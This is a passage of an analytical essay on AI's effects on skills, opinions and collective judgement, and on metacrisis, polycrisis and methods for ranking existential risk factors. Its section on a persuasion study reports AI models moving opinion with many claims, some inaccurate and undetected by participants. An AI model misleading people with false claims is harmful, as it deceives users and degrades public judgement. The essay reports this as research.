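A person's loss of skill matters more if other people rely on that skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which doctors became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of using it. The study, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025, covered colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI afterwards. That is a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

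The study compared two periods, and the patients or the workload might have changed between them. The loss of skill also matters mostly when the AI is unavailable, since trials have generally found that such systems help doctors find more growths while they are running. But they might well be unavailable in a catastrophe. If Kasirzadeh's imagined cyberattack on the power grid also shut down hospital AI, doctors would need the skills they had stopped practising. The study therefore gives some support to the idea of a weakened response, though only for one skill at a few hospitals.

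People who supervise AI need good judgement even while the AI is working. In one experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Human supervisors may therefore catch fewer errors than organisations assume. The evidence on critical thinking in general is weaker. A study of 666 people found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. This could mean that AI weakens critical thinking, or that people who dislike thinking hard use more AI.

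How much students learn with AI seems to depend a great deal on its design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in the practice sessions than students without one, but 17 percent worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. Another group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. Compared with the students without AI, they did 127 percent better in practice and about as well in the exam. So students can get help from AI without learning less, though perhaps not from an ordinary chatbot that simply answers their questions.

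Writing is a case where AI can help each person but make the group worse off. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. If the same thing happened across a whole culture, there would be less variety for Hanson's cultural selection to work on. But the experiment was much smaller than that, and participants wrote only one story each and could not read one another's work. Professional writers who noticed that everyone was using the same plot would have a reason to try something else.

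AI can also make opinions more alike. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot that favoured one side of an issue. Their texts moved towards that side, and so did the opinions they reported afterwards. If millions of people wrote with the same model, it could push their opinions in the same direction.

### Losing an argument to a machine

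In the writing experiment, the chatbot influenced people who had only wanted help with a text. Other researchers have tested how well AI persuades when persuasion is the goal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in the United Kingdom. It is a preprint, first posted in June and since revised. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. The AI models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

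The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation unrelated to politics did, compared with 6.9 points for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

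When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. Before these limits, its messages had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. The limits also reduced the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner had been making things up.

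That last result is the most relevant to collective judgement. A society's epistemic security depends partly on false arguments failing more often than true ones. In these conversations, the side that could produce more claims had the advantage, whether or not the claims were true. An unscrupulous organisation with a capable model could use this to mislead people about a pandemic or a war.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave nearly 7 pence more on average than those who talked about something else. Those who talked to Claude gave 21 pence more. But persuading someone to give away a few pence of an unexpected bonus is much easier than changing how they vote.

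These effects mostly faded. The researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither Claude's earlier appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

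A single conversation with AI therefore changes people's opinions only a little in the long run. But many people talk to chatbots every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. The experiments also left out most of what limits persuasion in ordinary life. The researchers paid people to have long conversations. Participants also spoke only to strangers, so an AI that is more persuasive than a debating champion might still be less persuasive than a family member.

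The same persuasive power can correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. Costello and other colleagues have since found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking to AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. Whether persuasive AI makes a society better or worse informed therefore depends on who uses it, what they use it for, and what it replaces. Arguing with a chatbot may be better for someone than spending the same time on a forum for conspiracy theorists.

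### From a million people to a whole society

The figures most likely to suggest a society-wide problem come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 percent had conversations that explicitly indicated suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users were in more than one group. With 1 billion weekly users, 0.1 percent is 1 million people.

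The number of people matters to a company deciding how its chatbot should answer someone who is suicidal, but it does not show that the chatbot made anyone suicidal. In US government surveys, about one in twenty adults reports having had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users even if it has no effect on them. If the number of users doubled and the rate stayed at 0.1 percent, the number in trouble would also double, even though each user was no more likely to be in trouble than before.

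Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose that 700 out of a million users really are psychotic or manic, and that a detector finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others. It will flag 630 people correctly and 999 people by mistake. (The error rates are invented, but OpenAI warns of the same problem and says that small changes in its methods could greatly alter its figures.)

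People also choose whether to use AI, so those who use it most may differ from everyone else. Someone in despair late at night may turn to a chatbot because nobody else is awake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that already vulnerable people tend to use AI more. Heavy users could therefore be in worse health than other people even if AI was helping them, just as hospital patients are less healthy than the general public even though hospitals treat them.

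The studies are also short, while the changes that worry Hanson or Kulveit and colleagues could take decades. The table shows how long each study lasted and which link to existential risk it supports.

| **Study** | **Evidence** | **Period covered** | **Link it supports** |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who's in Charge?* | 1.5 million Claude conversations | One week, with each conversation studied separately | Individual harm |
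| Fang and colleagues | Randomized trial with 981 adults | Four weeks | Individual harm, weakly |
| OpenAI | Estimates for ChatGPT's weekly users | One week at a time | Individual distress, cause unknown |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Colonoscopies before and after AI | About three months on each side | Individual skill loss, and perhaps a weaker response |
| Doshi and Hauser | About 300 short-story writers | One session | Less variety in a group |
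| Hackenburg and colleagues | 6,923 people in four experiments | Up to ten months | Weaker collective judgement, indirectly |

Even a much longer study of individuals would not show directly what was happening to a society. If rival campaigns used equally persuasive AI, millions of voters might change their minds in opposite directions without changing the election result. Conversely, a shift too small to matter in any one person could decide a close referendum if everyone shifted in the same direction.

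The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI can affect people's autonomy through their skills, beliefs and decisions, but that the effects vary between users and kinds of use. It mentions that many individual losses could add up until they pass a threshold and harm society more widely, but calls this "highly speculative" and says that researchers lack methods for detecting it. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but the lack of a measured effect on society gives little reassurance because researchers have hardly been able to look for one.

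None of the studies tested whether a loss was irreversible. Some results suggest that individual changes can fade or that companies can reduce the harm. Most of AI's effect on opinions disappeared within months, and OpenAI estimates that one update to its model cut undesirable responses to users in distress by 65 to 80 percent. But the participants lived among people and institutions that did not yet depend heavily on AI, so they had other people to talk to and other ways to learn. They might find it harder to recover if most people around them were equally dependent on AI.

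Researchers could start with the smaller question of whether individuals regain a skill after they stop using AI. The Polish study measured how well the doctors worked without AI only in the first few months after the hospitals introduced it, so it does not show whether their detection rate would have recovered if the hospitals had switched the AI off for a year.

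## Do the separate risks share a psychological or cultural cause?

Studies of AI users mostly examine one effect at a time, such as loneliness or lost skill, and researchers tend to study global risks separately too. *What could go wrong?* describes a project that used 1,714 documents and 54 interviews to list 153 possible crises, from stock market crashes to the militarization of space. Some writers think such lists hide the main problem, because most of the dangers have the same source.

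The term "metacrisis" refers to the claim that the separate global risks arise from common underlying causes. The Consilience Project's *About the Project*, which introduces a series of essays on technology and society, says the concept may serve as "a unified theory for making sense of the world". If the claim is true and the common cause is psychological or cultural, then addressing it would reduce the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at once.

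People who use the word "metacrisis" disagree about the common cause. *Metacrisis*, an online overview of the idea, separates writers who emphasise outer causes, such as economic incentives, from those who emphasise inner ones, such as habits of mind.

### Rivalry with powerful technology

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher who co-founded the Consilience Project, has done the most to popularise the term "metacrisis". He looks for "generator functions", structures that keep producing new risks, and the main one he names is rivalry combined with powerful technology. *The Psychological Drivers of the Metacrisis* (McGilchrist, Vervaeke and Schmachtenberger, 2023) discusses this idea and two alternatives.

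Schmachtenberger starts by comparing people with other predators. As orcas evolve to swim faster, so do the tuna they hunt, and neither gets far ahead. Human tools improve much faster than prey can adapt, yet people still have roughly the same motives as other animals. A polar bear with those motives can kill a few seals, but people can empty an ocean or build nuclear weapons.

Competition between societies makes this worse. A society that treats its forests as timber and its people as soldiers can raise a bigger army than its neighbour, which then has to copy it or lose. After many such contests, most of the surviving societies are good at gaining power, whatever their ancestors valued. Schmachtenberger says the values of Native Americans made little difference once colonisers arrived with better weapons.

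The result is what Scott Alexander called a multipolar trap, in which each party acts sensibly and all end up worse off. Hardly anyone wants climate change, for example, but a country that taxes carbon alone may lose industry to countries that do not.

This version predicts that a technology that gives its users an advantage will spread even when they can see the harm, and that replacing the people in charge will change little. It also predicts that solving problems one by one will often create new ones. After 1945, for example, nuclear deterrence and a new economic order helped prevent war between the superpowers, but the growth that followed put far more pressure on the environment. The remedy is to change the incentives and restrain people who seek power. According to *Metacrisis*, Schmachtenberger hopes for a "third attractor", a civilization that avoids both unsustainable market competition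 and dictatorship.

### A race between two sensible players

A simple game shows how much this version can explain without bad motives. Suppose that companies A and B are developing the same powerful AI system. Each can hold back and test it thoroughly, or race to release it first. (The numbers are invented, and higher is better.)

| | **B holds back** | **B races** |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
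| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B holds back, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This can happen even if neither company's leader is fanatical, badly educated or unhappy.

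A change of values could still remove the trap. Suppose each player adds the other's payoff to its own at some weight *w*, so that *w* = 0 means indifference and *w* = 1 means caring about the other as much as oneself. Holding back is then better when

3 + 3*w* > 4, if the other player holds back, and

4*w* > 1 + *w*, if the other player races.

Both conditions hold once *w* exceeds one third, because racing always raises the racer's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3. At a weight of one half, for example, holding back is worth 4.5 and racing is worth 4 in the first case. In the second case, holding back is worth 2 and racing is worth 1.5.

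Fining any company that raced by more than 1 point would also end the race, because selfish companies would hold back to avoid the fine. So the fact that better values would end the race does not show that bad values caused it. A remedy can work even if its absence did not cause the problem.

The example also shows the danger of a one-sided change. If A comes to care about B but B stays selfish, A holds back and gets 0, while B races and gets 4. A may then go out of business, leaving the industry to companies like B. Schmachtenberger makes this point when he says that promoting wisdom "where it will always lose" is not very interesting.

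Concern for others can even make a race worse. Suppose A's managers believe B is reckless and will harm millions of people if it wins. The more they care about those people, the more reason they have to race. So whether a change of values helps depends on what people believe about their rivals as well as how much they care.

### What one generation fails to pass on

Zak Stein, a philosopher of education who worked closely with Schmachtenberger, thinks the most pressing problems are "in our heads". *Metacrisis* reports that he divides the metacrisis into four connected crises of meaning, sense-making, capability and legitimacy. Roughly, people lack purpose, cannot agree on what is true, lack the skills that institutions need, and no longer accept those institutions' authority. He traces all four to education, by which he means everything that passes a culture from one generation to the next,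 including families, schools and the media.

An unsigned article by The Consilience Project similarly argues that an educational crisis occurs when technology changes faster than people can teach one another to live with it. For example, when the COVID-19 pandemic put tens of thousands of people in New Jersey out of work, the state's computers could not process their unemployment claims. The system used COBOL, an old programming language that few people still know well. At least twelve other states had similar or worse problems. According to the article, such failures make citizens doubt their government's competence.

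If this version is right, essential jobs will go unfilled where technology has changed fastest, services will get worse, and public trust will then fall. The remedy would be to plan for training when designing any new technology, and to create new kinds of educational institutions, as public schools once were.

The COBOL case supports the idea of a weakened response, since a state that cannot pay unemployment benefits will struggle in a worse disaster. But New Jersey was short of programmers, and it could fix that by paying them more or replacing the system. Failed education also doesn't explain the most serious dangers well, since the physicists who built the first atomic bombs had learned from some of the best teachers in the world.

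Stein could reply that those teachers passed on physics without the wisdom to use it, and he criticizes schools in the article for neglecting moral and emotional development. But that reply would make the explanation depend on values again, and the race shows that good values on one side may not be enough.

### Lost meaning and narrow attention

John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, stresses a loss of meaning. He begins with the fact that nobody can pay attention to everything. A chess player, for example, must ignore nearly all possible games, because there are more of them than atoms in the universe. People do the same in ordinary life, but they sometimes ignore what they need, which makes them prone to self-deception.

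Vervaeke thinks older cultures had practices to correct this, such as Buddhism's eightfold path, and communities to teach them. The modern West lost most of its own when its shared religious worldview declined. He says his students know where to find information but not where to find wisdom.

On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Vervaeke describes one way this could lead to physical danger. He says people meet some needs by having things and others by becoming a certain kind of person. When they confuse the two, they buy a car when they need to grow up. The car does not satisfy the need, so they may go on buying things, and their consumption could damage the environment without making them happier. If he is right, consumption and political fervour will grow where meaning declines. He recommends meditation, structured dialogue and other practices that people learn together.

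The evidence for a general loss of meaning is mixed. Vervaeke cites a 2019 British survey in which 80 percent of people found their lives meaningless. But in official surveys from about the same time, British adults gave an average score of nearly 8 out of 10 when asked how worthwhile the things they did were.

The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist blames a habit of narrow attention. A bird needs narrow attention to pick up a seed and broad attention to notice a hawk. He argues that the brain's left hemisphere specialises in the narrow kind, which lets us isolate things to use them, and the right in the broad kind, which lets us see them in context. He tells a fable in which a wise master appoints a clever emissary to run his administration. The emissary comes to think he knows everything and takes over, and the community falls into ruin. McGilchrist thinks narrow attention has taken over the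 modern West in this way, much as Heidegger thought calculation was crowding out reflection.

He predicts that civilizations flourish while they use both kinds of attention, then grow too large, rely on standardized administration and collapse. He sees this pattern in Greece, in Rome and in the West since the Renaissance. His remedy is to restore people's relationships with one another, with nature and with the sacred.

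Damage to the left side of the brain affects attention differently from damage to the right. After a stroke in the right hemisphere, for example, some patients stop noticing things on their left. But a society does not have hemispheres, so McGilchrist needs separate evidence of how its members paid attention before it declined. If he infers from the decline that their attention was narrow, he makes the mistake that Tainter found in earlier theories of decadence.

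### Can better values survive competition?

McGilchrist suggests that it might be enough to persuade about 3 percent of the world's influential people. Schmachtenberger answers that these people may be the hardest to persuade, since many became influential by being good at power games. Vervaeke says that people in powerful positions often tell him they feel disconnected and do not want the same for their children. That is some reason for hope, but people who seek out a scholar of meaning are unlikely to be typical, and an executive who feels disconnected may still race competitors.

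Vervaeke also points out that people do not always pursue their own gain. Someone who would take 20 dollars on its own may refuse it if another person gets 40 in the same deal, even though refusing leaves both with nothing. This shows that people care about fairness, but this kind of concern does not end the race. With the same weight *w* as before, accepting is worth 20 + 40*w* and refusing is worth 0, so a person would refuse only if *w* were below minus one half. A sense of fairness could still help to enforce an agreement, because cheating is less attractive when others will accept a loss to punish it.

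Vervaeke describes an experiment on saving for retirement that supports his case better. Academics heard the arguments for saving, and six months later none of them had started. They started saving after they practised imagining their future selves every day as a beloved relative, and those who practised more saved more. This suggests that people can train themselves to care about someone distant, but a future self is much easier to love than a rival company or a hostile state.

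Vervaeke's largest example is early Christianity, which spread a new ideal of love through an empire that admired power and glory. Schmachtenberger objects that people who wanted power then took control of the religion, which led followers of Jesus to run inquisitions. Vervaeke accepts this but says that some of the change survived. For instance, Romans had tolerated killing unwanted infants, which later Europeans regarded with horror.

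Both are partly right. Christianity seems to have changed how people treated one another within a society, sometimes for the better. It did much less to stop competition between societies. Britain, Germany and Russia were all officially Christian in 1914, yet they had spent years building up their armies and navies against one another. Their shared religion had not made any of them value its rivals' safety enough to hold back. Such rivalries between states are a large part of the problem of existential risk.

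Small groups have escaped such traps with fairly ordinary values. Jonathan Rowson, a writer on the metacrisis who stresses its inner side, draws on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage shared resources. One of her cases was the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. An official fined people who broke it. The villagers also had to trust one another enough to agree on the rule and obey it, so neither the inner nor the outer version alone accounts for their success. Countries face a harder problem because no council has the power to fine them all.

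### Is there a common cause at all?

In debates within effective altruism about why the field pays so little attention to the metacrisis, critics grant that several dangers exist and can make one another worse, but say it does not follow that they share a root cause. Advocates add to this doubt by disagreeing about what the cause is and when it began. In the Oxford conversation, Schmachtenberger dates the problem to the first stone tools, McGilchrist to the end of the seventeenth century, and Vervaeke to a movement in medieval philosophy. *Metacrisis* includes two more proposed causes, a "global intimacy disorder" from one book and the worldview of modernity from a paper by Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell.

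Such writers reply that rivalry itself depends on culture, because people compete ruthlessly only when they see others, and nature, as things to use. The race partly supports this, since the trap disappears once *w* is high enough. But a penalty also removes the trap, so calling one cause deeper than the other settles little. Knowing which cause people could change in time would be more useful.

Another criticism is that coordination problems are as old as history, so the word "crisis" makes them sound newer than they are. Schmachtenberger answers that more powerful technology has made old rivalries far more dangerous. This is a good answer, and it does not require human minds to have become worse. Rivalry could therefore be a shared cause of many new dangers even though it is very old.

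The claim is also hard to falsify. The Consilience Project's article suggests that changes in family life, diet, medication and the media could all be aspects of one educational crisis behind the decline in teenagers' mental health. If everything that affects young people counts as education, no evidence could show that the decline had a cause other than education.

The structural version makes the riskier prediction that fixing one problem at a time will fail or backfire. Some evidence supports this. In 1922, the major naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, and then began to compete in building cruisers. But in 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely succeeded. Some of the replacements warmed the climate, which fits the prediction, but in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well. They did this without ending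 their rivalries or changing how their citizens paid attention.

The ozone problem was probably easy because affordable substitutes existed, and a defender of the shared-cause theory could point this out. But if defenders call each success an easy case afterwards, no success can count against the theory. They would need to say beforehand which problems separate treaties can solve.

Critics also object to the remedies. Some prefer proposals with a clear mechanism and quick feedback, such as a change in voting rules. Others think that reforming society's incentives would require well-functioning institutions, which are the very thing that is missing, so they would rather support the institutions that still work. Defenders answer that averting one danger may achieve little if another then kills the people who were saved. They also suggest that a lack of something like trust could be limiting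 progress on many problems at once.

The defenders' point about trust is reasonable, but their own urgency is a reason to doubt the slower remedies. One of them estimated a 50% chance that civilization would permanently lose its capacities within thirty years. On that timeline, new schools would hardly have time to educate the people who have to prevent the loss.

McGilchrist and colleagues present their conversation as neither a comprehensive theory nor an approach to a solution, so it would be wrong to fault them for not providing a finished plan. Others, however, sometimes treat the metacrisis as if it already explained the state of the world.

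### Crises that cause one another

Researchers can study how crises connect without assuming a common root. A polycrisis is a set of crises in different global systems, such as food, finance and health, that affect one another and do more harm together than they would separately. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) says that a crisis begins when a fast trigger combines with slow stresses and pushes a system out of its usual state. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, banks spent years accumulating risky assets that few people understood, and the collapse of Lehman Brothers was the trigger.

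They describe three ways in which crises in different systems can become connected:

- **Common stresses:** one slow pressure weakens several systems. An ageing population, for example, strains both hospitals and government budgets.
- **Domino effects:** a crisis in one system sets off or worsens a crisis in another, as when a war between grain exporters raises food prices in distant countries.
- **Feedbacks between systems:** two crises keep making each other worse. Economic turmoil may bring nationalists to power, and their hostility to trade may then deepen the turmoil.

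Polycrisis research includes culture, since ideologies are among the things that pass a crisis from one system to another. Nationalism, for example, appears in many of the feedbacks that Lawrence and his co-authors describe. But polycrisis researchers treat nationalism as one cause among many, with causes of its own, and do not expect to find a single source behind everything. This separates their approach from metacrisis writing more clearly than attention to inner causes does, though some metacrisis writers cite that attention as the difference.

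Campbell, Hoeller and Benkaiouche (2026), in *Illuminating Limits*, accept that there is a metacrisis but find polycrisis more practical for teaching. They warn that talk of a metacrisis can reduce complicated causes to abstract "isms", such as colonialism or capitalism. Yet they name a core driver themselves, overshoot (using more than the Earth can sustain), which researchers can at least try to measure.

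The polycrisis approach has limits too. Many of the links its researchers draw between future crises are still speculative. It also focuses on sudden disruption, so it could overlook a stable catastrophe. For example, a world dictatorship that nobody could remove might have plenty of food and sound banks. The crises that brought it to power would count as part of a polycrisis, but the lasting loss it caused might not.

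### Telling a root from a chain

Records of which crises happened together cannot show whether they share a cause. Suppose that a financial crisis and a food crisis each occur in 10 percent of years, and that both occur in 2 percent. If they were unrelated, both would occur in only 1 percent. A shared cause, such as intense rivalry, could explain the difference. Suppose rivalry is intense in half of all years, and each crisis has an independent 20 percent chance of occurring in those years and no chance in others. Both would then occur in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2 percent of years.

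A chain could produce the same figures. Perhaps food crises occur in 20 percent of years with a financial crisis, because traders cannot borrow money to buy grain, and in just under 9 percent of other years. The two crises would again coincide in 2 percent of years.

Interventions would distinguish the two cases. If governments guaranteed loans to grain traders whenever banks failed, the rate at which the two crises coincide would stay at 2 percent in the first case and fall to about 0.9 percent in the second. Reducing rivalry would make both crises rarer in the first case and have no effect in the second. Evidence would favour the metacrisis approach if separate repairs keep failing while one underlying change reduces several risks at once. It would favour the polycrisis approach if breaking particular links keeps working, though each approach could be right about different risks.

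History offers some evidence about which root cause is more plausible, if there is one. People first settled New Zealand around 1300, and within about two centuries they had hunted the moa, a group of large flightless birds, to extinction. They had no capitalism, no scientific revolution and no Western philosophy. People can therefore destroy something they depend on without modern habits of mind, though those habits may still make it more common. The case fits Schmachtenberger's account better, because hunters with ordinary motives were killing prey that could not adapt to them.

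Researchers could also test the inner remedies directly by having volunteers spend some months on the practices that Vervaeke recommends, then play the race repeatedly for real money against people who had not done them. If the volunteers held back at first but began to race after losing a few rounds, the practices would have changed their values in a way that did not survive competition.

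## Can slow cultural and mental changes be measured and ranked against other risks?

A sceptic can accept that fanaticism, distrust and lost skills do harm and still want to leave them out of existential risk analysis. Governments and foundations have limited money, so they need to compare risks. An analyst can tell them roughly what an engineered virus might do and what a vaccine factory costs, but can offer very few comparable estimates for "cultural decay". The sceptic adds that nobody knows the probabilities, few remedies work, many people already work on these problems, and including them would draw attention away from pandemics, nuclear war and AI takeover.

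### Measuring a change in a culture

The complaint about vagueness is fair for labels such as "loss of meaning", since estimates of how common it is can vary widely between surveys. But researchers have measured some narrower changes for decades. The General Social Survey has asked Americans since 1972 whether most people can be trusted, and the share who said yes fell from 46 percent that year to 34 percent in 2018. Nobody knows, however, how much that twelve-point drop raises the chance that a quarantine fails, let alone the chance of extinction.

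For smaller disasters, researchers can sometimes take that step. In 1994, the Rwandan radio station RTLM urged its Hutu listeners to kill Tutsi. Hills blocked the signal in some villages, which allowed the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott to compare them with similar villages that received it. In a 2014 paper, he attributed about a tenth of the participation in the genocide to the broadcasts. His estimate is specific enough for other researchers to challenge, and some have.

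### Ord's formula for a risk factor

Ord took his method for comparing risk factors from research on disease. Health researchers divide deaths among causes such as cancer and heart attacks, but they also ask how many deaths would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord asks the same question about existential catastrophe. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* credits him with this concept and with its opposite, the security factor, which makes a catastrophe less likely. The contribution of a risk factor is

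P(catastrophe as things stand) − P(catastrophe if the factor were at its lowest)

Suppose the probability of an existential catastrophe this century is 10 percent, but would be 8 percent if distrust were as low as possible. Distrust then contributes 2 percentage points to the risk. A separate hazard with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe contributes at most 1 point, so distrust would matter more, even though it never kills anyone directly.

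Ord applied this reasoning to war between great powers. He guessed that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if it were certain that no such war would happen. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, war contributes about 1.7 percentage points, far more than all natural risks combined.

Deciding where to spend money requires not only the formula but also an estimate of how much the money would reduce each danger. Suppose that 100 million dollars would remove 1 percent of the distrust problem or 5 percent of the separate hazard. The first reduces the risk by 0.02 points and the second by 0.05, so the money is better spent on the smaller danger. Ranking dangers by size may therefore give quite a different order from ranking them by how much people can do about them.

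The phrase "at its lowest" is also unclear when applied to a culture. The lowest level of great-power war is no war, which is also the safest level. But a population with no distrust would be in danger when its government misled it, as when officials delayed the evacuation of Pripyat after the Chernobyl accident. A culture with the least possible drift might be unable to change at all, which would be a lock-in. For factors like these, an analyst should compare the present with the safest level people could plausibly reach, and explain why that level is the safest.

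Broad factors also rank high simply because they cover so much. "Humanity's failure to take existential risk seriously" could account for nearly all of the risk, since a wiser humanity would have prevented most of it. It would then rank above every hazard on the list, but that ranking would not help a government decide what to do next.

### Where would the two numbers come from?

Researchers disagree about the existing risk estimates against which slow cultural and mental changes would be ranked. Ord warns that his estimates for particular risks could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* expresses doubt that he can know them even that well, and concern that readers will anchor on them anyway. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that he greatly overestimates the risks from engineered pandemics and AI.

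If the 10 percent in the example could also be three times too high or too low, the true figure might be anywhere from 3.3 to 30 percent. A factor that accounts for a fifth of the risk would then contribute between 0.7 and 6 percentage points. If it accounts for only a twentieth, the range is 0.2 to 1.5 points. The hazard that contributes 1 point could rank above or below this factor, depending on which guesses the analyst prefers.

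The second number is harder to estimate because it describes a hypothetical world. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, the pseudonymous researcher poppinfresh (2022) tried to estimate war's contribution by breaking it into steps, such as a war becoming nuclear and a nuclear war leading to a severe nuclear winter, and estimating the chance of each. This gave a 1 to 2 percent chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war before 2100, close to Ord's guess. But poppinfresh does not consider the inputs very robust and expects some to change tenfold with more research.

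The model leaves out international tension, which poppinfresh describes as a shared worry about an imminent conflict. Tension could make governments develop dangerous weapons faster and cooperate less. It could also make them develop better defenses, and a divided world might avoid making the same mistake everywhere at once. poppinfresh was too uncertain about the net effect to put a number on it. This careful estimate of one of the best-studied risk factors therefore omits its most psychological part, which might reduce risk overall.

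Another way to estimate these risks is to ask experts and skilled forecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, debate for months. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The debate did little to close the gap. In 2025, the institute checked the forecasts that could be scored by then and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate and that both had underestimated progress in AI. More accurate participants were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the others, so a good short-range record does not show whose long-range estimate to believe.

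Elicitation would probably work even less well for cultural change, because forecasters get less feedback on it. Narrower questions might help, such as how many people would refuse a vaccine if trust fell by another ten points. *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) includes a survey of methods for estimating existential hazards, which concludes that none is perfect and that researchers should apply them more rigorously and openly.

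The sceptic's objection about uncertainty applies to other risks too. AI takeover is near the top of Ord's list, although it has never happened and so has no observed frequency. By contrast, NASA has good data on asteroids and puts the risk of a civilization-ending impact this century at essentially zero. If analysts excluded every danger without a well-founded probability, they would keep asteroid impacts and drop most of the risks that worry them. A better reason to treat culture differently is that researchers can test parts of the route to an AI or pandemic disaster, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Supporters of including culture need to identify parts of its route to disaster that researchers can also test.

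### Why contributions do not add up

Suppose the total risk is again 10 percent. Of this, 4 points are unrelated to distrust or fanaticism. The other 6 come from a plague that fanatics release, and the table shows two versions of how it could become existential. In the first, it does so only if distrust also ruins the response. In the second, a plague is so easy to release that a distrustful society will suffer one even without fanatics, and fanatics can defeat even a trusting society.

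| | **The plague needs both** | **Either is enough** |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 10% | 10% |
| Risk without distrust | 4% | 10% |
| Risk without fanaticism | 4% | 10% |
| Risk without either | 4% | 4% |
| Separate contributions, added together | 12 points | 0 points |
| Contribution of the two together | 6 points | 6 points |

In the first version, each factor contributes 6 points, and the sum is larger than the whole risk. In the second, each contributes nothing on its own, so someone who read the figures separately would ignore both. The first problem also occurs in medicine. Smoking and asbestos each multiply the risk of lung cancer, and some patients exposed to both would have stayed healthy if they had avoided just one, so the shares that doctors attribute to each cause can add up to more than 100 percent.

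Real cases probably fall between these two versions, so an analyst who includes several cultural factors should estimate what would happen if each changed alone and if all of them changed together.

### Finding a place on the list

Analysts can also include culture without giving it a number. In a 2018 paper that Beard and Hobson reprint, Shahar Avin and his co-authors classify global catastrophes by which critical system the threat damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. For example, an asteroid might raise dust that spreads through the atmosphere and blocks the sunlight that the food system needs, and people fail to prevent this because they cannot deflect the asteroid.

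Culture fits easily under the second and third questions. Avin and colleagues list ideas that encourage their own sharing, such as ideologies and viral videos, among the ways a threat can spread. The failures they list include short-term thinking in individuals, bad incentives in institutions and political conflicts between states. They give the example of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also promoted it, and groupthink made this conflict of interest worse.

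The scheme also fits a mainly cultural disaster such as the Xhosa cattle-killing. The critical system was food, the damage spread as people repeated the prophecy behind the slaughter, and chiefs who might have stopped the killing supported it.

The scheme is useful partly because it reveals remedies that work against several threats. Asteroids, huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars could all block the sun, so a way to produce food without sunlight would help in each case. Better communication about risk might similarly help with several failures of prevention. Avin and colleagues add that a remedy's priority also depends on probability, effectiveness and cost.

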